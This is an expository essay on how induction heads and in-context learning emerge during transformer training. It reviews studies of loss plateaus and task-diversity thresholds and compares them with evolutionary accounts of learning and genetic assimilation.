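An ordinary transformer needs two layers to form an induction head, which predicts C after B when C followed B earlier in the prompt. In the first layer, the key for C depends only on C and its position, so it doesn't contain the information that B came before. The circuit stores no list of pairs and works for any B and C, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The outer loop carries forward the rule, while the information that C followed B lasts only as long as the prompt.

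### The jump and its cause

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In that window, the usual measure of in-context learning (the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token) rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and stayed there for the rest of training. Nats are based on natural logarithms, so a drop of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as high a probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, taking a geometric average. The training loss also fell unusually fast in that window, which left a visible bump in the loss curve.

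For the large models, this window came between about 1% and 2% of the way through training. The rise lasted about as long as the flat period before it, and it looks abrupt mainly because the rest of the run is so long.

The change in the models' predictions fits the mechanism. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

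Two things that happen together may still have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest one possibility, that models learn at this point to combine layers in general, which could make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once. They therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In the changed models, each key was a mixture of the current key and the one before it:

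new key at position j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1),

where training sets s between 0 and 1 for each head. The key for C then already contains information about B, so the circuit no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change developed ICL that they otherwise lacked, and deeper models developed it earlier. This counts against the common cause in one-layer models, which have no layers to combine. But the change gives every head access to the previous token, so it could also have helped other mechanisms.

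Olsson and colleagues also removed individual heads from trained models and found that in small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head shows what the finished model needs, while changing the architecture tests what made the ability develop. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models and had only 15 checkpoints from each of those training runs, so the evidence for those models is mostly correlational.

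Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training sample contributed to the formation of induction heads in Pythia language models with 14 million to 160 million weights, then retrained the models on altered data. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had almost no effect. In-context learning changed in the same direction as the heads. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code.

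This is good evidence that repetitive data drives both changes, but it doesn't fully separate them, because removing repetitive text also removes training data for any other mechanism that exploits repetition. The models eventually reached similar head scores with or without the influential samples, so these samples affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed.

### In-context learning when copying is suppressed

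In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed their copying tests but also did more abstract work. One attended to the matching words in a translation. Another directed about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task. They therefore proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

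*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether abstract ICL depends on learning to copy. Its training method, HAPAX, ignores the model's error on any token that an induction head could predict. If "the Dursleys" has already appeared in a text, for example, the model isn't trained on completing the name again. This removed 31.7% of tokens from the training signal of a model with a billion weights.

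After 5,000 training steps, the HAPAX model continued a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so reduced training signal alone does not explain the loss of copying.

The abstract tasks required answers that the model could not simply copy. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Across 34 such tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some tasks, however, the correct answer sometimes appeared among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that excluded it, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Both models began to improve on these prompts at similar points in training, although the HAPAX model never showed the usual sudden change.

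The second comparison may make the HAPAX model look better than it is. Its training discourages repeating the examples, which helps it rule out wrong answers when the right one is never among them. HAPAX also weakened induction heads without eliminating them, so a small amount of copying might still contribute. Even so, abstract ICL does not seem to need the jump.

These results also show that most of the jump in the usual ICL measure, which averages over many kinds of ICL, comes from copying. In the HAPAX model, the measure got worse during training even as the model learned the abstract tasks. In the ordinary model, the measure did not jump when Şahin and colleagues calculated it only for tokens that copying could not predict. Explaining how induction heads form therefore does not explain how all kinds of ICL emerge.

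### Predicting when the heads appear

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict when induction heads begin to form. If each weight update uses B sequences of C tokens, the heads begin to form after about

N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and model size made no significant difference. Olsson and colleagues had also found the same window in models of different sizes, though most of those models had trained on the same data in the same order.

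According to the formula, doubling the number of sequences per update increases the tokens needed for the heads to appear by 55% but reduces the number of updates by 23%. Anyone claiming that one model acquires ICL sooner than another therefore has to specify whether they are measuring training in tokens or updates.

The timing also varied little when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training setups with different random seeds. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, by contrast, a population had to wait for chance to produce the right combination of genes. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, using many examples in each update, so it depends less on a single lucky event.

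The amount of repetition in the text affected how steeply the heads' scores rose, but had no significant effect on when the rise began. Chen and colleagues' repeated samples may therefore have steepened the rise more than they made it start earlier. Induction heads also seem to need a minimum amount of repetition to form. Aoyama and colleagues saw none when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of the text chunks contained a repeated pair of tokens. These models were trained on a billion tokens, so the heads might have formed with more training.

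### A jump in the amount of data

Lavie and colleagues found a transition in one-layer networks that depends on the amount of training data, not the number of training steps. Their copying task corresponds to the recording step of an induction circuit.

Their theory describes a network's attention with two numbers, called order parameters after the quantities that physicists use to tell one phase of matter from another. One, c₁, measures attention spread evenly over the sequence. The other, c₂, measures attention to the previous token. For a sequence of L tokens, the table of attention weights is

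G = c₁ · E/L + c₂ · S/√L,

where E has a 1 in every entry and S has a 1 only where a position meets the one before it. With 25 tokens, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0 mean that each position gives 1/25 of its attention to every token. The network then knows how often each token occurs but not which came last. If c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 5, each position gives all its attention to the previous token, which solves the task.

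The theory gives each combination of the two numbers a score, which is the network's error on the training data plus a penalty for attention patterns that would be unlikely if the weights were random. The combination with the lowest score is the best solution, and the error matters more as the amount of data increases.

Standard softmax attention forces each position's attention weights to add up to 1, so more attention to the previous token means less for the rest, which leaves only one number free to vary. With little data, the best solution is nearly even attention. As the data increases, a separate minimum develops where the network copies. The two minima are equally deep at about 300 training sequences, and beyond that the copying solution is better. The best solution therefore jumps from nearly even attention to copying, with no intermediate stage. Physicists call this a first-order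 transition, and the freezing of water is an example.

Linear attention has no such constraint, so the attention layer can start by contributing nothing. The theory predicts that uniform attention begins to grow continuously from zero at about 23 sequences, though in the experiments this happened at about 100. Attention to the previous token then gradually takes over, starting at around 300 to 400 sequences. Since the task is the same, the form of attention determines whether the transition is abrupt or gradual.

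Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition comes without warning. A researcher comparing fully trained softmax networks in order of data size would see no sign of copying until the jump. A single network might still show early signs of copying during training, because partway through it has not yet settled on the best solution for its data. Jumps across data sizes and jumps during training are easy to confuse in language models, where more steps usually also mean more data. The theory also leaves out the matching step and the structure of real text. A two-layer model might behave differently, and Lavie and colleagues name that as the next case to study.

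### Three parts that depend on one another

Training runs of small models with the whole circuit show why the loss can stay flat and then drop. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that sees a list of labeled items, then one of those items again, and has to give its label. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors that represent the items and labels, so it has 280,000 weights if D is 100. Muşat and colleagues proved that if all the weights start at zero and the data has no preferred direction, training can move them in only 19 directions, however large the model is.

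In Muşat and colleagues' experiments, only three of these directions mattered by the end. One makes each label attend to the item before it (recording), one makes the final item attend to the matching label (matching), and one outputs that label (copying). When they let the model change only in these three directions, the loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly sooner.

They also proved that the three parts always emerge in the same order, and that the total time grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed, which seems to conflict with this result, but the tasks differ. In the simplified task, the model makes one scored prediction per list, and a longer list mainly adds wrong labels. In a language model, a longer context adds more predictions to learn from and more repeated pairs.

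Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use a simple model to explain how three such parts can produce a jump. Only the product of the parts affects the loss. In a version with single numbers, let the parts be a, b and c, and let their product have a target of 1. The loss is then (1 − abc)²/2, and gradient descent increases a at the rate

bc(1 − abc).

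If b and c are both 0.1, their product slows the learning of a by a factor of 100. The table shows what happens when all three parts start at 0.1 and learn together.

| Time | Size of each part | Product of the parts | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 99% |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 80% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 34% |
| 9.5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 8% |

By time 5, each part has doubled in size, but the loss has fallen by only about 1%. Most of the fall comes between times 8 and 9.5. If b and c were already finished, a would grow from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units of time, quickly at first and then more slowly, with no plateau.

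In this example, even a barely formed part of the induction head makes the other parts slightly more useful, and gradient descent can act on this small improvement long before it is visible in the loss. This is an important difference from Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where selection did not favour an organism with one wrong connection over one with ten.

### What happens in a real network during the plateau

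Singh and colleagues tested this explanation on a two-layer transformer. Each sequence showed two labelled handwritten characters, then a third of the same kind as one of them, whose label the model had to give. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model could not memorise them. It soon learned to choose one of the two labels it had just seen, which made it right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose quickly to over 99.9%.

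The researchers then repeated the training while holding some of the circuit's computations at their correct values from the start. They call this clamping. Because the model no longer has to learn the clamped computations, the loss curve shows how it learns the rest:

- With correct attention to the previous token supplied, the plateau and drop were much the same.
- With the whole recording step supplied, the drop took about 75,000 training steps, compared with 200,000 in the original run.
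- With recording and matching supplied, the model learned to copy smoothly, without a plateau.
- With recording and copying supplied, it learned to match almost as smoothly.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from the interaction of recording, matching and copying. Separating these steps also explains delays in the jump. Training on more kinds of characters made only matching harder to learn, and using more labels made only copying harder to learn. Either change delayed the jump in the full model.

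Barez and colleagues describe the jump differently, as the combined effect of many attention heads that each develop gradually. Several induction heads formed in these models, and their effects added up. But when Singh and colleagues left only one head active in the second layer, the model's loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly. A jump therefore doesn't require many heads, though having more of them made learning faster.

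Each part learns smoothly when clamping puts the others in place. In an ordinary run the others are not already in place, so clamping does not show that the parts grow during the plateau. To detect hidden progress, researchers have to measure the parts while the loss is still flat.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read a list of 16 numbers and add each number to the one before it, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The correct attention pattern is known, so they could measure the share of attention on the right positions. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rose noticeably while the loss barely fell.

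Gopalani and Hu also changed the attention directly. Multiplying the attention to the right positions by 10 made the model learn sooner, and reducing it to a half or a fifth lengthened the plateau. When they gave a new network the embeddings and attention weights of a trained one, the plateau almost disappeared. Transferring the weights of the other main layers did not help. The slow improvement in attention therefore caused much of the plateau. Most of these experiments used linear attention, where Lavie and colleagues would expect gradual change, but softmax attention gave similar results. A jump in the best solution as data increases is thus compatible with gradual progress inside a network during training.

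The evidence for hidden progress towards induction heads in language models is less direct. Chen and colleagues found that the influential samples were spread evenly through the part of training they studied, and that induction scores still rose when they ignored 95% of the data. They conclude that the heads develop steadily. But these results show that useful data arrives throughout the period, and they don't measure how much of the circuit exists at each step.

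The standard score for induction heads gives little warning before a model's predictions improve. It measures how much attention a head pays to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In an example from Aoyama and colleagues, this score jumped at about the same time as the correct token's average rank among the model's predictions improved. Accuracy rose slightly later because it counts a prediction only when the correct token ranks first. An earlier signal would probably have to track recording, matching and copying separately.

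Such measures are also easier to find once the finished model is understood. Gopalani and Hu could measure progress because they knew which positions the finished model should attend to. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs comes from work like this, where researchers analyse a finished mechanism and then look for its beginnings in saved copies of the model. A useful forecast would have to identify a circuit's parts before anyone has seen the finished circuit.

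## The number of training tasks at which networks begin to learn from context

In Singh and colleagues' study of induction heads, the labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to get them from the prompt. If a training set repeats the same tasks, a network can store the answers in its weights instead. Whether it can also learn new tasks depends largely on how many different tasks it was trained on.

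Suppose each prompt is a series of flips of one coin, and the network has to predict the next flip. If all the training prompts came from two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 90%, the best method is to store those two numbers and use the prompt to work out which coin is being flipped. After three heads and a tail, the 90% coin is about 11 times as likely as the other, and the predicted chance of heads is 84%. If the training coins had every possible bias, the best method would be to count the flips and estimate the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which gives 67% for the same flips.

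Recognition is more accurate on the two training coins but fails on others. After a long series of flips of a fair coin, the network would assign almost all its probability to the 20% coin. Each extra training coin lengthens the list the network has to store and reduces the advantage of recognition. With a thousand coins spread over the whole range, the two methods give nearly the same predictions. Both methods are ICL because they use the prompt, but only the counting method works on tasks absent from training.

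### Learning within an episode

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next, on a gambling problem with two levers. Each lever paid out with its own probability, and the program drew new probabilities for every episode of 100 pulls. The network's inputs included its last choice and the reward that followed. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs of levers.

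The network lost less reward per episode than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for such problems, but more than the optimal method, the Gittins index. Without the reward input, it did no better than chance. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical configuration would have done worse. Still, the results show that an outer loop of ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an inner loop that learns in its own way. The network held what it learned about a pair of levers only in its activity and lost it at the end of the episode.

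*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used the same approach and explains why it works. If different tasks require different behaviour and the network isn't told which task it has, it can earn a high reward only by using what has happened so far. With ten pulls on five levers, the network earned 6.7 on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index and 5.0 for random choices. With 500 pulls on 50 levers, it earned 439, compared with 464 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate the index's choices, so the outer loop had failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

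### From memorising to learning new tasks

The lever problems were unlimited in number, so the networks had no list of tasks to memorise. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of tasks by making thousands of them from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels by a random matrix, which scrambled every image in the same way, and shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might have the label 7. A transformer had to label each image after seeing the earlier images and their labels.

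Kirsch and colleagues compared accuracy at the beginning and end of a sequence. After training on a small number of tasks, the network did equally well on the first image and the last, because it had memorised the tasks. With more tasks, accuracy rose within a sequence, but only on tasks from training, which the network was learning to recognise. With at least 2^13 (8,192) tasks and a large enough network, accuracy also rose on new scramblings, and even on pictures of clothing. After 99 examples, a network trained on digits labelled the next image correctly 74% of the time on new digit tasks and 62% of the time on clothing, compared with 10% for guessing.

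A recurrent network of the type that Wang and colleagues used reached only 25% on the digits. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. A recurrent network has to compress all earlier inputs into a fixed set of activations, while a transformer can access every earlier position. Across several architectures, the size of this memory was a much better predictor of how well a network learned from examples than the number of weights was.

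The change was also abrupt over training time. With many tasks, the loss barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the loss on new tasks rose, as the network memorised small biases in its training data. Kirsch and colleagues found several ways to shorten the plateau:

- Using more tasks in each weight update made the gradient less noisy.
- Changing the optimiser so that it scaled up very small gradients more than halved the plateau.
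- Giving a fraction of each batch the same shuffling of labels removed the plateau completely, and the network still went on to learn new tasks.

Adding tasks lengthened the plateau, so a network with more than enough tasks to learn from context could still be on the plateau when training stopped at 50,000 steps. A researcher who looked only at finished runs might conclude that too much task diversity prevents learning from context.

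### A threshold in linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. Each task was a rule that multiplies eight input numbers by eight hidden weights, adds the results and includes some noise. A prompt gave up to 16 examples of inputs and outputs. The researchers compared transformers with two ideal methods:

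- **Recognition** averages the stored weight vectors from training, giving each one a share proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is its total squared error on the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise.
- **Ridge regression** calculates the weights directly as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X contains the inputs in the prompt and y the outputs. It needs no list of rules.

Recognition gives the lowest possible training loss, however many rules there are. A perfectly trained network would therefore match ridge regression on new rules only if there were so many training rules that the two methods gave the same predictions.

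Real networks matched recognition only up to about 64 rules, and there they did badly on new rules. With more rules, they moved towards ridge regression. To find the threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the networks more training data without adding rules. With 1,024 to 16,384 rules, the extra data moved the networks towards recognition. With 32,768 or more, it moved them towards ridge regression, even though recognition would have given a lower training loss.

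For a given amount of training, performance changed smoothly with the number of rules. Raventós and colleagues expect the change to become steeper with more data per rule, and to become a true jump only with infinite data per rule. They also don't describe a sudden improvement during training. Small networks trained on fewer rules than the threshold first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it, while those trained on more rules kept approaching it, even over two million steps.

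The threshold depends on both the network and the tasks. It was only about 2,048 to 4,096 rules for a smaller transformer, and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered it. The threshold roughly doubled when the number of inputs doubled from 8 to 16, and again from 16 to 32.

The networks failed to store the rules even though they had enough data. With 32,768 rules, a network that trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 saw each rule about 3,900 times, with 16 examples each time, and a rule has only eight unknown numbers. Either the network had no room for the rules or it learned them too slowly.

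### Two mechanisms that compete on speed

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found that learning speed could explain the threshold in a one-layer transformer. Each prompt contained 100 items, each with one of two labels, then repeated one item without its label. The network could copy the label from the prompt or memorise every item's label (in-weights learning, or IWL). It learned to copy only if training used more than about 10,000 different items, even though the part of the network that memorised had enough capacity for at least 50,000.

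The two mechanisms compete because the same errors drive both. Early in training, the copying mechanism develops at a rate proportional to c/N, where N is the number of items in the prompt and c is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. c starts at about one half and falls as memorisation proceeds. If it reaches zero before copying has developed, no errors remain to drive copying. This resembles the hiding effect, with errors in place of fitness differences.

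The number of items, K, affects the time needed to develop copying only through this competition, while the time needed to memorise the items grows as K^0.7. The threshold is the value of K at which the two times are equal. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the time needed for copying, so it should multiply the threshold by 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, which is almost exactly the measured increase.

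The change was sharp both over training time and as the number of items increased. During training, accuracy on new items stayed at chance and then rose quickly to 100%. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 items, close to the threshold, varying only the random seed. Most either learned to copy fairly early or never did during the run. According to their theory, the time a network takes to learn copying depends exponentially on a starting value in its attention mechanism, so a small random difference can determine which of the competing mechanisms it learns. The random seed mattered much more than in Aoyama and colleagues' language models, where the timing of induction heads varied little between seeds.

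A slight imbalance between the labels in the prompt also helped. When labels are random, one of them is usually a little more common, and the repeated item is slightly more likely to have that label. The attention mechanism can learn from this imbalance before it can find the right item. When Nguyen and Reddy used exactly 50 items of each label, the threshold rose greatly and many networks never learned to copy.

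### One threshold from speed, another from capacity

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) presents evidence that both speed and capacity matter, but at different numbers of tasks. The sequences used ten symbols, and each task was a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. A two-layer transformer could recognise which table had produced a sequence, or use an induction head to count what had followed each symbol earlier in the prompt.

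With fewer than about 94 tables, the network learned to recognise those tables and did badly on new ones. With more, it first based its predictions on how common each symbol was, then abruptly developed an induction head and could handle new tables. Near 94 tables, separate runs again split into two groups. To test whether learning speed determined this threshold, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving part of the network the identity of the table in use, the threshold rose tenfold.

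In a simplified network with eight trainable parameters, not counting those for position, the researchers could track how the induction head developed during the plateau. Weak regularities in the data steadily strengthened both attention to the previous symbol and the matching of earlier symbols from the start, while the loss stayed almost flat. Once both were strong enough, the loss fell suddenly. In the full network, the time until this drop did not depend on the number of tables, as long as that number was above the threshold.

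With between 94 and about 7,000 tables, the network later began to replace the induction head with recognition. This took longer with more tables, and the time grew so steeply that it would become infinite at about 7,000. That figure is an extrapolation, since no finite run can show that a network will never switch. Extrapolating from the share of tables that the networks memorised gave about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues attribute this second threshold to limited capacity. In a model of the recognition mechanism alone, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised task into predictions lowered the threshold tenfold.

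### Better fit against greater complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted which method a network would use without looking at its weights. They treated training as a gradual weighing of evidence between recognition and a general method such as counting or ridge regression. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of recognition is

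γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with recognition, and ΔC is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence builds up. In the coin example, the counting formula is equally short for any number of coins, but the list needed for recognition grows with each coin, so ΔC rises with the number of tasks. Meanwhile, ΔL falls because the two methods become more alike. The network therefore uses the general method early in training and recognition later.

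Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each method needs, and fitted only three constants. In three kinds of task, including linear regression, the calculated odds correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the trained networks were to each method. Behaviour changed fastest near equal odds, both over training time and as the number of tasks varied. But this change is the later switch from the general method to recognition. The theory applies only once these two methods already predict better than simpler ones, so it doesn't explain a sudden drop after an early plateau.

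The formula implies that adding tasks delays the switch disproportionately, and the experimental results matched this. Raventós and colleagues had reported that networks with very diverse training only move closer to the general method, but Wurgaft and colleagues, consistent with the formula, saw a slow drift towards recognition even at high diversity. Some apparent thresholds may therefore only be the number of tasks at which the switch takes longer than the training run.

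*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the timing of in-context learning from the data alone, without fitted constants. Each document has T words drawn at random from one of D topics, and each topic has its own probabilities for a vocabulary of V words. A network can store the topics or estimate the probabilities by counting the words in the prompt. The theory predicts that counting becomes learnable at about V²/(2TG) documents, where G is the average advantage of counting, in nats, over treating all words as equally likely, and that storing the topics takes about DV/T documents.

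Only the number of documents needed for storage depends on the number of topics. With 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, the formulas give roughly 17 documents for counting and 128 for storage. With 4,096 topics, the figure for storage rises to roughly 1,024. One-layer transformers followed both formulas. These results compare the best checkpoints from separate runs with different amounts of data, so they don't show how fast any network changed during training. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that networks will always switch to the stored topics as data grows, unless limited capacity or training prevents it. Gibson and colleagues' second threshold would be such a limit.

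### Why the two kinds of sharpness can come apart

A network's performance on new tasks can depend on the number of training tasks even if nothing changes abruptly during training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the exact course of training for a simplified attention layer that learns linear regression and has only one trained weight matrix. The excess training loss is a sum of exponentially shrinking terms, so it falls fastest at the start and cannot stay flat before a sudden drop. The error on new problems still rose during training when there were few tasks and fell steadily when there were many. In an induction circuit, by contrast, the loss plateaus because several parts have to develop together.

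The number of tasks can also have a gradual effect. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the number of training prompts at 1.2 million. The gap between performance on familiar and new tasks narrowed for both types of network tested, though in one type this was partly because performance on the familiar tasks got worse.

The table compares the main experiments with Chalmers's evolved learning rules.

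| What changes from task to task | Tasks needed to handle new ones | Change over task number | Change over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question (Chalmers) | About 10 | Gradual in averages of ten runs | Early rise, no long plateau |
| Scrambling of images and labels | At least 8,192 | Distinct phases | Abrupt after a plateau |
| Regression rule with eight weights | 16,384 to 32,768 | Smooth, steeper with more data | No jump reported |
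| Item and its label | About 10,000 | Sharp | Abrupt after a plateau |
| Table of symbol probabilities | About 94 | Sharp | Abrupt after a plateau |

The numbers in the second column measure different things. Memorising an item's label takes one bit, while a table for ten symbols contains 90 independent probabilities, so 94 tables contain 8,460. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a language model's training data into tasks, so these thresholds can't be used to predict how much text a language model needs to begin learning from context.

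Selection and gradient descent can nevertheless both settle on a solution that works only for the training tasks when there are few of them. Adding tasks makes such a solution less useful or harder to find, which gives a general method the advantage. This supports the prediction that an outer loop is more likely to produce a general learner as the number of tasks grows, at least where the tasks share a structure that a general method can use.

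The similar thresholds in Chalmers's simulations and in transformers don't show that the same process sets both. Chalmers's short genomes encoded only a learning rule, so they had little room for task-specific answers. This may be why ten tasks were enough, since larger transformers also needed more tasks than smaller ones. There is no evidence that two mechanisms competed on speed in Chalmers's populations. Such competition should split runs near the threshold into two groups, but the published averages would hide the split. The similarity also concerns only the number of tasks, not how long each task stays the same, which is central to evolutionary explanations of plasticity.

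## Predicting from evolutionary biology when transformers use context

In most of the experiments that varied the number of tasks, an answer that a network had stored stayed correct for the rest of training. But biologists explain plasticity largely by what happens when answers that were once good stop being correct. Ku and colleagues used that theory to predict when a transformer will rely on its prompt and when on its weights. Their study is the most direct test so far of the prompt matching, which treats processing one prompt as a lifetime.

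### When plasticity pays

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, describe the standard expectation that variable environments favour learning and constant ones favour fixed, inherited responses. A plastic organism also needs a reliable cue for which response to produce.

Suppose an insect can lay its eggs on either of two plants, and the better plant is the same one as in its parents' generation 90% of the time. An insect that inherits a preference for the plant that was better for its parents is then right 90% of the time. Choosing by smell, a form of plasticity, does better if smell identifies the better plant 95% of the time, but worse if it does so only 80% of the time. If the better plant is as likely to change as to stay the same, the inherited preference is right only half the time, and even a smell that is right 80% of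 the time is far better. If plasticity itself reduces fitness, the cue must be more reliable for plasticity to do better.

Over 30 generations of fruit flies, Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how consistently the same action was best, and concluded that both factors matter for the evolution of learning. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial. They warn, however, that "change" means different things in different models.

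The length of a lifetime also matters. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) showed this with a gambling problem in which an agent chooses between two levers for a fixed number of turns. One lever always pays 0. The other pays a noisy reward whose average is drawn for each lifetime from a normal distribution centred on −1. If the standard deviation is 1, the noisy lever is better in 16% of lifetimes. Knowing when to use it would gain the agent about 0.083 per turn, averaged over all lifetimes, but each turn spent testing it loses 1 on average. In a lifetime of ten turns, even one test loses more than it can gain, so the agent should never choose the noisy lever. In a lifetime of 100 turns, testing is worthwhile if seven or fewer tests are enough to find out whether the lever is good. Fixed behaviour can therefore be best even when the right choice varies between lifetimes, if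 each lifetime is too short for the agent to benefit from learning it.

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on this problem, and whether the networks explored largely matched the theory's predictions. Near the boundary, where exploring was only slightly better, they trained 1,000 networks with different random seeds. Some never touched the noisy lever, and the others explored and learned. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike.

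### How Waddington's flies lost their need for heat

Ku and colleagues compare the heat-shock experiment in Waddington's *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953) with a switch from ICL to IWL. Each generation of pupae spent four hours at 40°C. In the first few generations, 23% to 36% of the heated flies had the selected trait, a broken or missing cross-vein. By generation 20, selection had raised the share to 98%.

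Waddington also examined unheated flies in each generation. None had the trait until generation 14, when a few appeared, and by generation 16 only 1–2% had it. Breeding from these flies produced four lines in which 67–95% of flies developed the trait at normal temperature.

Waddington's explanation is that many genes push slightly towards the trait, but development normally corrects for them. Heat weakens that correction, so flies with more of these genes show the trait and selection can act on them. A fly with enough of these genes shows the trait even without heat. This explains why no unheated flies showed the trait for 13 generations, even as the genes behind it became more common.

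Waddington's experiment shows how a trait triggered by the environment can become inborn, but it doesn't test whether stable environments remove plasticity. He selected for the trait itself, which had no known use, and no fly gained anything by responding less to heat.

Heat may not be necessary. In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on extra wing veins. In a genetically mixed population, the trait persisted without heat from the eighth generation, mainly because selection had favoured alleles already present at the start. The trait also evolved when they selected for it without ever heating the flies.

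### Separate controls for stability and cue reliability

Ku and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on two tasks. All 128 prompts in a batch share one state of the environment, which can change between batches.

In the first task, a prompt gives ten points on a sine wave, and the network has to predict the wave's value at another position. Random noise on the ten points makes the cue less reliable. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the stability. Before each batch, the program updates the wave's height and phase by the rule

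new value = α × old value + (1 − α) × random value.

The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each of its 1,623 characters has a current label, 0 or 1. A prompt shows two labelled characters and then a new drawing of one of them, and the network has to predict the label of the new drawing. The network can copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. Cue reliability is the probability that a label in the prompt is correct. Stability uses the same scale as before, with α = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that a character keeps its label from one batch to the next. The program redraws every label at random when α is 0 and never changes a label when α is 1.

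For each task, Ku and colleagues combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of cue reliability. Nine more settings varied the number of characters. They ran each of the 273 settings with three random seeds, for a total of 819 training runs of 50,000 steps each.

To find out which strategy a network prefers, they gave it noise-free prompts from a new task that conflicted with the current state of its training environment. They then compared its prediction with both possible answers. If E_ICL is the error against the answer that the prompt implies, and E_IWL the error against the answer from training, the preference score is

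S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL).

A score of 1 means complete reliance on the prompt, and 0 means complete reliance on the weights. Suppose that the prompt implies a value of 1.2 and the current training wave has a value of −0.8 at the same position:

| Network's prediction | Squared error against the prompt | Squared error against training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
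| −0.6 | 3.24 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

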